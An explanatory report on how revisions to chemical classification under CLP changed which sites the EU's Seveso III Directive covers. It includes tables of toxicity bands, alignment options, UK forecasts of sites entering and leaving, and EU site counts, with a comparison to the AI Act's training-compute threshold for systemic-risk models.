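# Revising hazard thresholds when the underlying classification system changes: Seveso III and the EU AI Act

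## How legal thresholds depend on classifications and measurements

A hazard threshold is the number at which duties under a safety law begin. For example, European law on chemical accidents applies to a site whose only dangerous substance is chlorine only if it stores at least 10 tonnes. European law on artificial intelligence places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

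Legislators like such numbers because companies and inspectors can check them. Weighing the chlorine is much easier than working out how many people a leak might kill. A threshold also needs a rule for what to count. That rule is trivial for chlorine, but for "acutely toxic substances, Category 2" it requires a system of tests and definitions, which other officials maintain for other purposes and revise on their own schedule. Their revisions can change which sites the accident law covers, even if legislators don't amend that law.

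### Which sites Seveso III covers

The chemical law is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. It is meant to prevent major accidents involving dangerous substances and to limit the harm when they happen. It has applied since 1 June 2015, when it replaced an earlier directive, Seveso II.

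The rules apply to an "establishment", the whole location under one operator's control, so tanks in opposite corners of a refinery count together. Establishments fall into two tiers. A lower-tier operator must notify the authorities of what is on the site, and write and carry out a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator ("top tier" in UK sources) must also produce an internal emergency plan and a safety report, which sets out the possible accident scenarios and the measures against them. Public authorities normally draw up a second emergency plan for the area outside the site. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless the authority bases its inspection programme on a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

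Annex I of the European Union's directive sets the threshold quantities for both tiers. Part 1 lists hazard categories. Category H1, for the most acutely toxic substances, has a lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes and an upper-tier threshold of 20 tonnes. For category H2, one step less toxic, the thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes. Part 2 lists 48 named substances with their own thresholds, which override those of the categories. The thresholds for chlorine, for example, are 10 and 25 tonnes. Some named substances have far lower thresholds than any category. Methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal in 1984, puts a site in the upper tier at 0.15 tonnes.

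Most sites hold more than one dangerous substance, and an operator could otherwise stay just under every threshold at once. So where no single substance reaches its threshold, the operator divides each quantity q by the threshold Q for that substance or category and adds up the results. The site is in the tier if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of a liquid in category H2. Neither reaches its lower-tier threshold, but their fractions of those thresholds add up to 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, so the site is in the lower tier. With the upper-tier thresholds, the sum is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, which is below the 1 needed for the upper tier.

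The operator calculates this sum separately for health hazards, physical hazards (mainly fire and explosion) and environmental hazards, and the threshold is met if any one total is 1 or more. A substance that is both toxic and flammable counts towards both the health and physical totals. The operator uses the largest amount present, or likely to be present, at any one time.

### How a substance gets its toxicity category

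Annex I relies on another law, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), to determine whether that liquid belongs in H2. This law is known as CLP (classification, labelling and packaging). CLP follows the Globally Harmonised System (GHS), a United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals in the same way across countries. CLP replaced an EU scheme from 1967 that classed poisons as "very toxic", "toxic" or "harmful".

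Under both schemes the category depends mainly on two measurements, which Wilday, Fraser and colleagues, in *Estimating possible impact of the Seveso III Directive for the UK*, define. The LD50 is the dose that kills half of a test population. The LC50 is the concentration that kills half of a test population in a four-hour exposure, and it serves for substances that people might breathe in. A low value means a more poisonous substance. The boundaries below are those in reachonline.eu's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic*, a copy of the CLP criteria, with the Seveso III thresholds alongside. (Vapours and aerosols have boundaries of their own.)

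| CLP acute toxicity category | Swallowed: LD50, mg per kg of body weight | Through the skin: LD50, mg per kg | Inhaled gas: LC50, parts per million | Seveso III thresholds, lower / upper tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | up to 5 | up to 50 | up to 100 | 5 / 20 tonnes |
| 2 | over 5, up to 50 | over 50, up to 200 | over 100, up to 500 | 50 / 200 tonnes |
| 3 | over 50, up to 300 | over 200, up to 1,000 | over 500, up to 2,500 | 50 / 200 tonnes for inhalation; otherwise none, with a narrow exception for swallowed substances that lack other data |
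| 4 | over 300, up to 2,000 | over 1,000, up to 2,000 | over 2,500, up to 20,000 | none |

Toxicity varies continuously, but the legal quantities change in large steps. A substance with an oral LD50 of 6 mg/kg is in Category 2 and has a lower-tier threshold of 50 tonnes, assuming that no other route of exposure puts it in a more toxic category. If a better study finds that the true value is 4 mg/kg, the threshold falls to 5 tonnes.

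The site in the example could likewise change status with no change to its tanks or their contents. If new data move its liquid from Category 2 to Category 1, the site enters the upper tier, because 25 tonnes exceeds the 20-tonne upper-tier threshold for H1. If the data move the liquid to Category 4, it drops out of the sum, only chlorine's 0.6 remains, and the directive no longer applies to the site.

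Reclassification is routine. The Committee for Risk Assessment of the European Chemicals Agency gives opinions on proposed changes, and European Union regulations then introduce, update or delete the official classifications. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote in its 2010 proposal for Seveso III that new classifications under CLP would "automatically impact on the scope of the Seveso legislation". Annex I works as a moving reference, a legal cross-reference that incorporates later changes to the text it cites.

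### The AI Act's counterpart

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law's implementation. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are an obvious example. Every provider of such a model has some duties, mostly about documentation and copyright.

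A smaller class, models with systemic risk, carries more obligations. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because that is hard to test directly, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) (*Article 51*, European Commission edition, showing the law as at 27 July 2026). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers normally use for decimals. The count is cumulative, so it isn't limited to the final training run.

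According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

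Like Seveso III, the AI Act attaches duties to a numerical threshold, but its threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute has less legal force. Under Seveso III, a site that holds enough of a listed substance is covered even if its operator shows that the storage is unusually safe. The provider of an AI model above the compute threshold can argue in its notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

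This looseness makes sense because the two laws rely on different kinds of measurement. Seveso III combines the LD50, a direct if crude measurement of how poisonous something is, with the tonnes on site. The AI Act uses training compute, a measurement of what went into making a model, as a proxy for the model's capabilities, with no underlying equivalent of the toxicity test. The Act's preamble, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

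### Three ways for coverage to change

**EU institutions can amend the number in the law.** Seveso III gave the industrial chemical methyl acrylate its own entry in Annex I, with a lower-tier threshold of 500 tonnes, compared with 50 tonnes for category H2. Amending Annex I is mostly up to Parliament and the Council of member-state governments, the EU's two legislative bodies. Under the AI Act, the Commission amends the compute threshold by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of an EU law unless Parliament or the Council objects.

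Amending the classification or measuring rule that a threshold depends on can change what the threshold covers. Wilday and colleagues report that in 2013 the Committee for Risk Assessment supported putting nitric acid in acute toxicity Category 1 for inhalation, the class with a 5-tonne threshold. For AI, the equivalent would be a new rule on which computations count towards the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

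**The threshold has stayed fixed as the technology has changed.** In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the AI Act's threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months.

As technology changes, a fixed compute threshold can cover too many models or too few. Developers train ever larger models, so more and more models exceed the 10^25 threshold without being close to the most advanced. Better algorithms also let developers get the same capabilities from less compute, so a model could match the leaders and still fall below the threshold. The provider's right to contest its model's classification helps with the first problem, and the Commission's power to designate models helps with the second, but each applies to one model at a time. The legal definition of high-impact capabilities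 adjusts without amendment, since each new leading model raises the standard that others must match, but the 10^25 figure stays the same until it is amended.

The first two routes can produce a coverage shock, a sudden change in which sites or models a law covers, caused by a revision rather than by anything the operators did. Seveso III allows for this in its deadlines. An operator who brings in enough chemicals to cross a threshold must send the notification before making the change. If a site crosses a threshold for any other reason, such as a reclassification, the operator has a year to send the notification and write the prevention policy, and two years to submit a safety report if the site is upper-tier.

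### Net change and gross turnover

Net change and gross turnover both measure the size of a coverage shock. Net change is the number of sites or models that enter a law's coverage minus the number that leave, and gross turnover is the sum of those two numbers. Net change can be small even when gross turnover is large.

Before Seveso III, Wilday and colleagues, who worked for Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory and Health and Safety Executive, estimated how several possible ways of fitting the directive to CLP would affect the UK's 940 Seveso sites. Under one option, which the negotiators did not choose, 10.3 sites would enter and 10.0 would leave, for a net change of +0.3 and a gross turnover of 20.3. (The fractions come from adding up probabilities, and the estimates are rough.) Under another rejected option, no sites would enter and 22 would leave, for a net change of −22 and a turnover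 of 22. Measured by turnover, the two options are about equally disruptive, even though only the second would noticeably change the total number of sites.

Turnover matters because entries and exits affect different people. An operator whose site enters has to write a prevention policy. When another site leaves, people nearby lose the notifications and inspections that the directive required there. Turnover doesn't count sites that stay under the directive but switch tiers. Under the option with the +0.3 net change, about 14 more sites would have switched, most of them from the upper tier to the lower, where operators don't have to write a safety report.

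When legislators change one number on an unchanged scale, items move in only one direction, so the net change in coverage equals the turnover. Raising the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations can only remove models from the presumption of high-impact capabilities, and lowering it can only add them. Replacing the scale can put some items in a stricter class and others in a milder one, so net change and turnover can differ. Seveso's drafters faced this problem when CLP replaced the old classification system. The European Commission concluded in 2010 that no one-to-one translation was possible, mainly because the old "toxic" and "very toxic" categories did not correspond to the new Categories 1 to 3, which CLP also divides by swallowing, skin contact and inhalation.

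## Translating Seveso's toxicity categories into the new chemical classes

Seveso II, the directive in force before 2015, had two pairs of thresholds for poisons. A "very toxic" substance put a site in the lower tier at 5 tonnes and in the upper tier at 20. For a "toxic" substance, the thresholds were 50 and 200 tonnes. The mildest class, "harmful", had no thresholds. When CLP replaced these three classes with four numbered categories, the EU had to decide which categories would get which of the old thresholds in Seveso III.

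Most of the boundaries differ between the old and new classes, so this took more than relabelling. The old limits below come from *Characteristic Properties of Dangerous Substances*, a schedule in UK legislation, and the new ones from the copy of the CLP criteria at reachonline.eu. All are LD50 or LC50 values. "Aerosol" here means airborne dust or mist.

| Route of exposure | Old "very toxic" | Old "toxic" | CLP Category 1 | CLP Category 2 | CLP Category 3 |
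| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swallowed, mg/kg | up to 25 | 25–200 | up to 5 | 5–50 | 50–300 |
| Through the skin, mg/kg | up to 50 | 50–400 | up to 50 | 50–200 | 200–1,000 |
| Inhaled vapour, mg/litre | up to 0.5 | 0.5–2 | up to 0.5 | 0.5–2 | 2–10 |
| Inhaled aerosol, mg/litre | up to 0.25 | 0.25–1 | up to 0.05 | 0.05–0.5 | 0.5–1 |
| Inhaled gas | up to 0.5 mg/litre | 0.5–2 mg/litre | up to 100 ppm | 100–500 ppm | 500–2,500 ppm |

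For vapours, "very toxic" corresponds exactly to Category 1 and "toxic" to Category 2. For swallowed substances there is no exact match, because the old "toxic" class ended at 200 mg/kg, which is inside Category 3. Covering Category 3 adds substances between 200 and 300 mg/kg that used to be only "harmful", while leaving it out drops everything between 50 and 200 mg/kg. The same problem arises for skin exposure, where the old "toxic" class ended at 400 mg/kg. Covering Category 3 there would add a much wider band of "harmful" substances, from 400 to 1,000 mg/kg.

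The categories also differ at the most toxic end of the scale. A substance with an oral LD50 of 10 mg/kg was "very toxic", but CLP puts it in Category 2. Aerosols with an LC50 between 0.05 and 0.25 mg/litre also move from "very toxic" to Category 2.

For gases, the units changed as well. The old limits were in milligrams per litre, the weight of gas in the air. CLP uses parts per million (ppm), which is in effect a count of molecules. Converting between them requires the molar mass M, the weight in grams of a fixed number of molecules. At room temperature, roughly,

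ppm = 24,000 × (mg per litre) ÷ M

No single boundary in ppm could reproduce the old "toxic" limit of 2 mg/litre for all gases, because the conversion depends on molar mass. For ammonia, with a molar mass of 17, the limit is about 2,800 ppm, which is above the top of Category 3. For a gas with a molar mass of 100, it is 480 ppm, just below the bottom of Category 3.

### What the technical group recommended

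In 2006, the national authorities in charge of Seveso II decided to set up a working group on the problem. It brought together officials, industry representatives and technical experts, with a secretary from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. *Application of GHS Substances Classification Criteria for the Identification of Seveso Establishments* (Gyenes, 2011) reports on the group's six meetings, which began in February 2008.

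The group aimed to avoid any reduction in protection, which meant, for example, making no significant changes to the thresholds of relevant substances already covered. It also aimed to avoid extending the directive unless the risk of a major hazard was significant. Under its remit, the system was to be clear and simple and to keep the CLP categories intact as far as possible.

One early option would have met the two objectives almost exactly. It would have kept Category 3 substances in scope if their LD50 or LC50 fell within the old "toxic" limits. For swallowing and skin contact, the substance's physical form (or, for skin, how quickly the body absorbs it) also had to make harm plausible in an accident. The test converted gas concentrations from ppm back into mg/litre. Because this effectively kept the old scale, operators would have needed the underlying toxicity values as well as the category,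 which is hard to reconcile with a simple system that keeps the new categories whole.

Another option, a "decision tree", ranked the exposure routes by how often they matter in major accidents. Inhalation came first. Skin toxicity counted only if there were no inhalation data, and oral toxicity only if there were no data for either of the other routes.

By the sixth meeting the group was leaning towards covering substances up to Category 3 for swallowing, aerosols and gases, but only up to Category 2 for skin contact and vapours. Gases aside, this is as close to the old outer limits as whole categories allow. It matches them exactly for vapours and aerosols, adds a narrow band of swallowed substances, and drops the skin-contact band between 200 and 400 mg/kg. The group also wanted to list by name some formerly "very toxic" substances now in Category 2, so that they would keep their low thresholds.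 These were not firm recommendations, because the group marked its health entries as "to be decided" after an impact assessment.

### Six ways to align the categories

Wilday and colleagues list six alignments discussed during the negotiations. All six give Category 1 the old "very toxic" thresholds and Category 2 the old "toxic" ones, but they differ in which Category 3 exposure routes are grouped with Category 2. The last row adds the JRC group's preference for comparison.

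| Alignment | Swallowed | Skin | Vapour | Aerosol | Gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | no | no | no | no | no |
| E* (proposed) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E (adopted) | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| X | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Y | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Y* | no | no | no | no | yes |
| *JRC group's preference* | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) used E*, citing "the most likely and relevant exposure routes in the event of a major accident". In forming its preference, the group had mostly tried to keep the boundaries where they were, whereas the Commission considered how a leak reaches people. They may breathe in the chemical or get it on their skin, but they are unlikely to swallow it.

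Parliament and the Council adopted E, which drops the skin route from Category 3. According to Wilday and colleagues, alignments X, Y and Y* had a practical drawback. They covered Category 3 for only some physical states, but safety data sheets don't always show whether an inhalation result is for a gas, a vapour or an aerosol. The JRC group's preferred option would have had the same drawback because it covered aerosols and gases but not vapours.

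The table's "no" for swallowed substances under E has an exception. Note 7 to Annex I of the European Union's directive puts a substance in oral Category 3 into H2 if neither an inhalation nor a skin-contact classification can be derived, for example because the data are inconclusive. A powder with an oral LD50 of 100 mg/kg would therefore have a 50-tonne threshold if nobody had usable inhalation or skin data, but its toxicity wouldn't count towards any threshold if tests placed it in Category 4 for inhalation. The last step of the group's decision tree treats missing data in much the same way. The Commission had proposed a more complicated rule, under which the missing inhalation or skin value would be estimated from the routes that did have data.

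### Two worked examples

Suppose a site stores 25 tonnes of a solid with an oral LD50 of 10 mg/kg and no other substances that count toward the Seveso thresholds. No other exposure route puts the solid in a stricter category.

- Under Seveso II the solid was "very toxic". The site had 25/20 = 1.25 times the upper-tier quantity, so it was in the upper tier.
- Under Seveso III the solid is in Category 2. The site has 25/50 = 0.5 times the lower-tier quantity, so it is out of scope.

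The site goes directly from the upper tier to out of scope because the new lower-tier threshold (50 tonnes) is higher than the old upper-tier threshold (20 tonnes). The same applies to any site with at least 20 but less than 50 tonnes of this solid.

Suppose another site stores 60 tonnes of a liquid whose vapour has an LC50 of 5 mg/litre. Again, the site holds nothing else that counts towards the thresholds, and the liquid has no other relevant hazard.

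- Under Seveso II the liquid was "harmful", so the site was out of scope however much it stored.
- Under Seveso III the liquid is in Category 3 for inhalation, which belongs to H2. The site has 60/50 = 1.2 times the lower-tier quantity and 60/200 = 0.3 times the upper-tier quantity, so it enters the lower tier.

With 200 tonnes, this site would have gone straight from no Seveso duties to the upper tier.

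### Named substances as corrections

Where the new mapping gave the wrong result for a substance, the drafters could correct it by giving that substance its own entry in Annex I. The adopted Annex I has 14 entries that Seveso II lacked. The Commission had proposed only three of them: boron trifluoride, hydrogen sulphide and anhydrous ammonia.

Boron trifluoride and hydrogen sulphide were classed as "very toxic" under the old system, but CLP puts them in Category 2 because the units changed. For hydrogen sulphide, which has a molar mass of 34, the old "very toxic" limit equals about 350 ppm, while the Category 1 limit is 100 ppm. Seveso III lists both gases by name and keeps their thresholds at 5 and 20 tonnes. A site with 25 tonnes of boron trifluoride therefore stays in the upper tier, although the same amount of an unnamed Category 2 toxic substance would not bring the site into scope.

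Ammonia is usually grouped with these two, and Wilday and colleagues describe all three as light gases that would otherwise have lost coverage. Gyenes says instead that ammonia needed its own entry because it would otherwise have become subject to much stricter thresholds, and the category thresholds in Annex I support this. CLP classes ammonia as a flammable gas, and flammable gases have thresholds of 10 and 50 tonnes, compared with the 50 and 200 tonnes ammonia had as a "toxic" substance. Ammonia meets the criteria for Category 1 flammable gases, but its official classification is Category 2, a compromise that reflects how hard it is to ignite. The 10-tonne threshold would have applied in either category.

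Three amines, including piperidine, also have entries in Annex I at the old "toxic" thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes. The JRC group had listed them as candidates for entries in case the new mapping put them in a milder class. The Commission's draft left them out but covered Category 3 toxicity through the skin. The final text doesn't cover that category, which is presumably why the amines needed entries. The group's other candidate was vitamin D2 powder, which was "very toxic" under the old system and falls in Category 2 for oral toxicity. An entry would have kept its thresholds at 5 and 20 tonnes, but Annex I doesn't list it.

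Seven other entries work in the opposite direction and give substances higher thresholds than H2 would.

| Named substance | Lower / upper tier, tonnes |
| --- | --- |
| Methyl acrylate, propylamine, 2-methyl-3-butenenitrile, 3-methylpyridine, 1-bromo-3-chloropropane | 500 / 2,000 |
| Tert-butyl acrylate | 200 / 500 |
| Dazomet | 100 / 200 |
| *H2, for comparison* | *50 / 200* |

Dazomet has a higher threshold only at the lower tier. For all seven substances, the lowest applicable quantities count if the substance is held under conditions that put it in one of the two stricter classes of flammable liquid, for example above its boiling point.

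Wilday and colleagues explain where some of these entries came from. Their survey of UK sites identified five substances with the most potential to bring new sites under the directive: methyl acrylate, tert-butyl acrylate, dazomet, diisopropylamine and dipropylamine. They write that all five became named substances with higher thresholds, but the European Union's Annex I lists only the first three. (The propylamine in the table is a different compound from the two missing ones.)

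The JRC group discussed how naming substances can lead to unequal treatment of similar ones if legislators name only those they know about. General categories avoid this. The UK researchers admitted that they may have missed substances that would bring new sites into scope. An operator who stores one of those substances has no special entry to rely on.

The last of the 14 entries concerns harm to water. It gives weak sodium hypochlorite mixtures thresholds of 200 and 500 tonnes, at least twice the usual quantities for their class, which keeps household bleach out of scope in most cases.

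### Spray cans and flammable liquids

Fire hazards were easier to translate than toxicity. Gyenes describes direct matches for several classes, such as flammable and oxidising gases. Spray cans were harder because Seveso II treated them by their flammable contents, while CLP classifies the can as a whole. The group considered setting thresholds by how flammable the can was, but warehouse databases didn't record that, so it divided cans by their contents. The adopted thresholds are 150 and 500 tonnes for cans that contain a flammable gas or a very flammable liquid, and 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes for other flammable cans.

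The 150-tonne figure is close to the old rule. An analysis for the group assumed that the cans contain an average of 30% liquefied petroleum gas. On that assumption, 150 tonnes of cans contain 45 tonnes of gas, slightly less than the 50-tonne threshold for the gas alone. A site just below the old threshold could therefore be just above the new one.

The classes for liquids depend on the flash point, the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite. The European Commission's *General Classification and Labelling Requirements for Dangerous Substances and Preparations* set out the old limits of 21 °C and 55 °C. CLP moved them to 23 °C and 60 °C, so liquids with flash points between 55 °C and 60 °C could count as flammable for the first time.

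CLP also lets suppliers leave a liquid with a flash point above 35 °C out of the flammable class if it doesn't sustain combustion in a test. Such a liquid can still be dangerous when hot or under pressure, so Annex I applies the 60 °C flash point limit directly to liquids kept under those conditions. CLP also no longer classes some substances with explosive properties as explosives, so Annex I refers to the test method that the old system used.

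### Protection and scope under the adopted mapping

The official aim was to keep the level of protection while changing the scope as little as possible. The next table compares Seveso III with Seveso II for substances that have no entry of their own and no stricter classification by another route.

| Route of exposure | Left the scope | Thresholds ten times higher | Entered the scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
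| Swallowed | 50–200 mg/kg, unless other data are missing | 5–25 mg/kg | only where other data are missing |
| Skin | 200–400 mg/kg | none | none |
| Vapour | none | none | 2–10 mg/litre |
| Aerosol | none | 0.05–0.25 mg/litre | none |
| Gas (most gases) | none | from 100 ppm to the old "very toxic" limit | from the old "toxic" limit to 2,500 ppm |

The mapping falls short of the JRC group's first objective. Some "toxic" substances dropped out of the directive, and some "very toxic" ones got thresholds ten times as high. In the mapping's defence, most of these losses concern swallowing and skin contact. The group noted that people are generally not expected to swallow significant amounts of a chemical after an accidental release, so a 5-tonne threshold for a substance that is dangerous only when swallowed may have prevented very little. That argument would be harder to make for aerosols,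 which people breathe in.

 

The vapour route is a test of the second objective, to avoid unnecessary extension. The old and new boundaries matched exactly, so the drafters could have kept coverage the same by stopping at Category 2. Instead, they extended it to vapours up to five times less toxic than the old limit. If inhalation is the main concern in an accident, this improves protection. But the higher thresholds for methyl acrylate, tert-butyl acrylate and dazomet weaken that justification, because the UK researchers singled these substances out for the number of sites they would bring into scope. Wilday and colleagues don't report that these substances were less dangerous than others in their category.

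The European Commission expected its version of the mapping to have a "very limited impact on scope". That can't be checked from the width of the bands alone, because the impact depends on how many sites store chemicals that fall within them.

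## How many sites entered and left Seveso after the 2015 change

In 2010 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned a survey of all the sites then registered under Seveso II, about 1,100, to find out how many of them held chemicals in the affected bands. A quarter replied, according to HSE's later impact assessment, an annex to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (Northern Ireland)* (2015).

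The survey asked for the tonnage of each chemical that an earlier study had identified as likely to change class. It also asked about anything else on site that the old system classed as very toxic, toxic or harmful. Tonnage doesn't show which category a substance falls into under the new system, so HSE also requested safety data sheets, in which suppliers describe a chemical's hazards. HSE received about 1,650 sheets, all on paper. Wilday and colleagues had expected the data in them to be imperfect but found them even worse. The sheets rarely gave enough information to determine a mixture's new category.

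The researchers then judged each site as a whole. A site with a reclassified chemical may keep its status because it holds only a small amount, or because its flammable stocks put it in the same tier anyway. Since most inventories had gaps, they gave each site a probability of changing status: 0 for no change, 0.1 for a possible change, 0.6 for a probable one and 1 for a definite one. They had enough information on 188 sites and scaled the results up to the UK's 940.

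That scaling multiplies everything by five, so one definite change in the sample counts as five sites in the forecast, and one possible change counts as half a site.

### Forecasts for the six alignments

The table shows what the survey implied for each alignment of the toxicity categories that the negotiators discussed, without accounting for new named substances. Turnover is entries plus exits.

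| Alignment | Enter | Leave | Net change | Turnover | Lower to upper tier | Upper to lower tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 0 | 22.0 | −22.0 | 22.0 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Y | 10.3 | 10.0 | +0.3 | 20.3 | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| X | 31.5 | 18.5 | +13.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| E (adopted) | 33.3 | 18.5 | +14.8 | 51.8 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Y* | 31.5 | 10.5 | +21.0 | 42.0 | 0 | 8.5 |
| E* (proposed) | 43.6 | 18.5 | +25.1 | 62.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |

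Under E, more than 50 sites enter or leave, for a net gain of about 15. The 33.3 entries correspond to fewer than seven sites in the sample, so judging two of them differently could have changed the forecast by ten.

The figures for Y* are hard to believe. Y covers everything that Y* covers, plus some substances that are toxic when swallowed, so it should bring in at least as many sites, but the table shows only a third as many. E also covers everything that Y* covers, yet it loses 18.5 sites while Y* loses 10.5. These contradictions disappear without the Y* row, so the error is probably in that row.

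### Sites that regulators had no data on

The number of sites entering was the weakest part of the forecast for every alignment. A site that is out of scope has no duty to tell the regulator what it stores, and the survey went only to sites already in scope. It could show fairly directly which of those sites might leave, but not which new ones might enter.

Wilday and colleagues estimated the number of newcomers in two ways. In the first, which they call crude, they counted the already covered sites that held enough of a newly covered substance to put them in the upper tier, even if they were already there for other reasons. They then assumed that the number of newcomers would be the same. There is no obvious reason for the two numbers to match, since a newly covered solvent might be common at large chemical works and rare elsewhere, or the other way round.

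The second estimate started from a list of the substances that would newly count. After an internet search for their industrial uses, an experienced process safety engineer judged how many new sites each substance would bring in, and a second engineer reviewed the judgements. This method at least looks for the right sites, but it can only find users of substances already on the list.

For E*, the crude estimate and the engineer's estimate roughly agree, at 44 and 50 newcomers. For E, the adopted alignment, they give 33 and 10, so the choice of method determines whether the number of sites rises or falls. With 18.5 exits, the engineer's estimate gives a net change of −8.5, compared with +14.8 on the crude estimate.

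One later comparison supports the engineer's figures. E* differs from E only in covering Category 3 toxicity through the skin, which adds 40 sites by the engineer's figures and about 10 by the crude ones. Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), a consultancy study for the European Commission, cites an estimate by the UK authorities that covering this category would add 55 sites, and an industry estimate of 110 for Germany. The UK figure is much closer to 40 than to 10, although the authorities may have drawn on the same research.

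### The forecast for the final text

The final directive combined E with the new named substances. The researchers had better data by then. An HSE toxicologist had reviewed the substances the survey flagged as changing scope and removed more than half, mostly because the data sheets were so poor. The researchers also compared the flagged substances with a new classification inventory from the European Chemicals Agency.

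The review rechecked only substances that the survey had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't find missed cases. The researchers therefore treated the reviewed figures as a lower bound and the unreviewed ones as an upper bound.

HSE published its own forecast in October 2014. It covered only Great Britain, which had 937 sites, and also included changes unrelated to toxicity. HSE expected eight lower-tier sites that stored spray cans to leave and four that stored sodium hypochlorite (bleach) to enter.

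| Change in status | Wilday and colleagues, lower bound | Wilday and colleagues, upper bound | HSE, estimate A | HSE, estimate B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter | 1.5 | 25.5 | 5 to 6 | 17 |
| Leave | 15.4 | 21.5 | 24 | 30 |
| Net change | −13.9 | +4 | −18 | −13 |
| Turnover | 16.9 | 47 | about 30 | 47 |
| Lower to upper tier | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Upper to lower tier | 10.9 | 19.9 | 12 | 21 |

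The range from −14 to +4 in the first forecast comes almost entirely from the crude count of newcomers. The engineer's method gave 4.5 newcomers for the lower bound and 10 for the upper, which makes the net change about −11 in both cases. Wilday and colleagues suspected that the crude upper count of 25.5 was too high, and HSE's upper figure of 17 is well below it even with the four bleach sites included. A small net decrease was the best guess available before the directive applied.

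HSE noted that the forecast did not account for one of the new rules, under which chemicals in a pipeline inside the site boundary count even if the site stores no other covered substance. HSE decided against further research because it expected the rule to affect few sites.

HSE's figures suggest that 61% of covered sites held at least one substance whose treatment changed, but only 4% to 6% of them were likely to leave or switch tiers.

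HSE estimated that the change in scope would save industry a net total of about £1.4 million over ten years. Operators whose sites left or moved down a tier would save £2.6 million to £4.7 million, while those whose sites entered or moved up would pay £0.55 million to £3.9 million. An operator whose site entered the lower tier would pay £15,000 to £23,000 at the start and £9,000 to £11,000 a year after that. For a site that went straight into the upper tier, the safety report alone would cost £100,000 to £135,000.

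These sums are small compared with the £40 million net cost that HSE expected from the new regulations as a whole. About half of that was for updating safety reports, mostly at sites that were already in the upper tier.

### Site counts before and after 2015

In assessing its 2010 proposal, the European Commission expected at most 350 sites to enter Seveso across the EU and about 400 to leave, according to Amec Foster Wheeler. The evidence was probably weaker than the UK's. Wilday and colleagues report that the consultants who studied the options for the Commission had looked at how many substances would change scope, which doesn't translate directly into a number of sites.

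Member states regularly report how many sites they have. The totals below for 2011 and 2014 come from the European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017), and those for 2018 and 2022 come from its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which gives the 2018 total with and without the UK.

| Year | Directive in force | All member states at the time | Without the UK |
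| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | Seveso II | 10,314 | – |
| 2014 | Seveso II | 11,297 | about 10,370 |
| 2018 | Seveso III | 11,776 | 10,836 |
| 2022 | Seveso III | 11,059 | 11,059 |

The total number of sites rose by 479 between the last count under Seveso II and the first under Seveso III, or about 120 a year. It had risen faster in the three years before, when Seveso II still applied, by 983 or about 330 a year. No country joined the EU between the two counts, so enlargement can't explain the later rise. The new classification might, and the European Commission mentions the change of scope as part of the context, but the total was already growing without it.

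Germany accounts for 859 of the 983 sites added in the earlier rise. The European Commission wrote that the data didn't explain the increase, and suggested economic expansion, better implementation or stricter classification of substances as possible reasons. Amec Foster Wheeler doubted that economic expansion was the reason, since the EU economy grew by only 0.2% in 2013 and 1.5% in 2014.

Part of the reported German rise may not be real. Member states submit periodic reports and also send data to eSPIRS, a Commission database of Seveso sites. Amec Foster Wheeler's figures from eSPIRS show 2,398 German sites in 2014, while Germany's report for that year gives 3,264. The reported increase implies a 2011 total of 2,405, so the jump does not appear in the database. Germany may not have updated its database entries, or it may have changed how it counted sites for the reports.

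The statistics also have classification problems. Between 2012 and 2014, the number of sites in eSPIRS under "processing of metals" fell by 104, while the number under "processing of ferrous metals" rose by 102. Amec Foster Wheeler think one or more countries probably moved existing sites from the first heading to the second.

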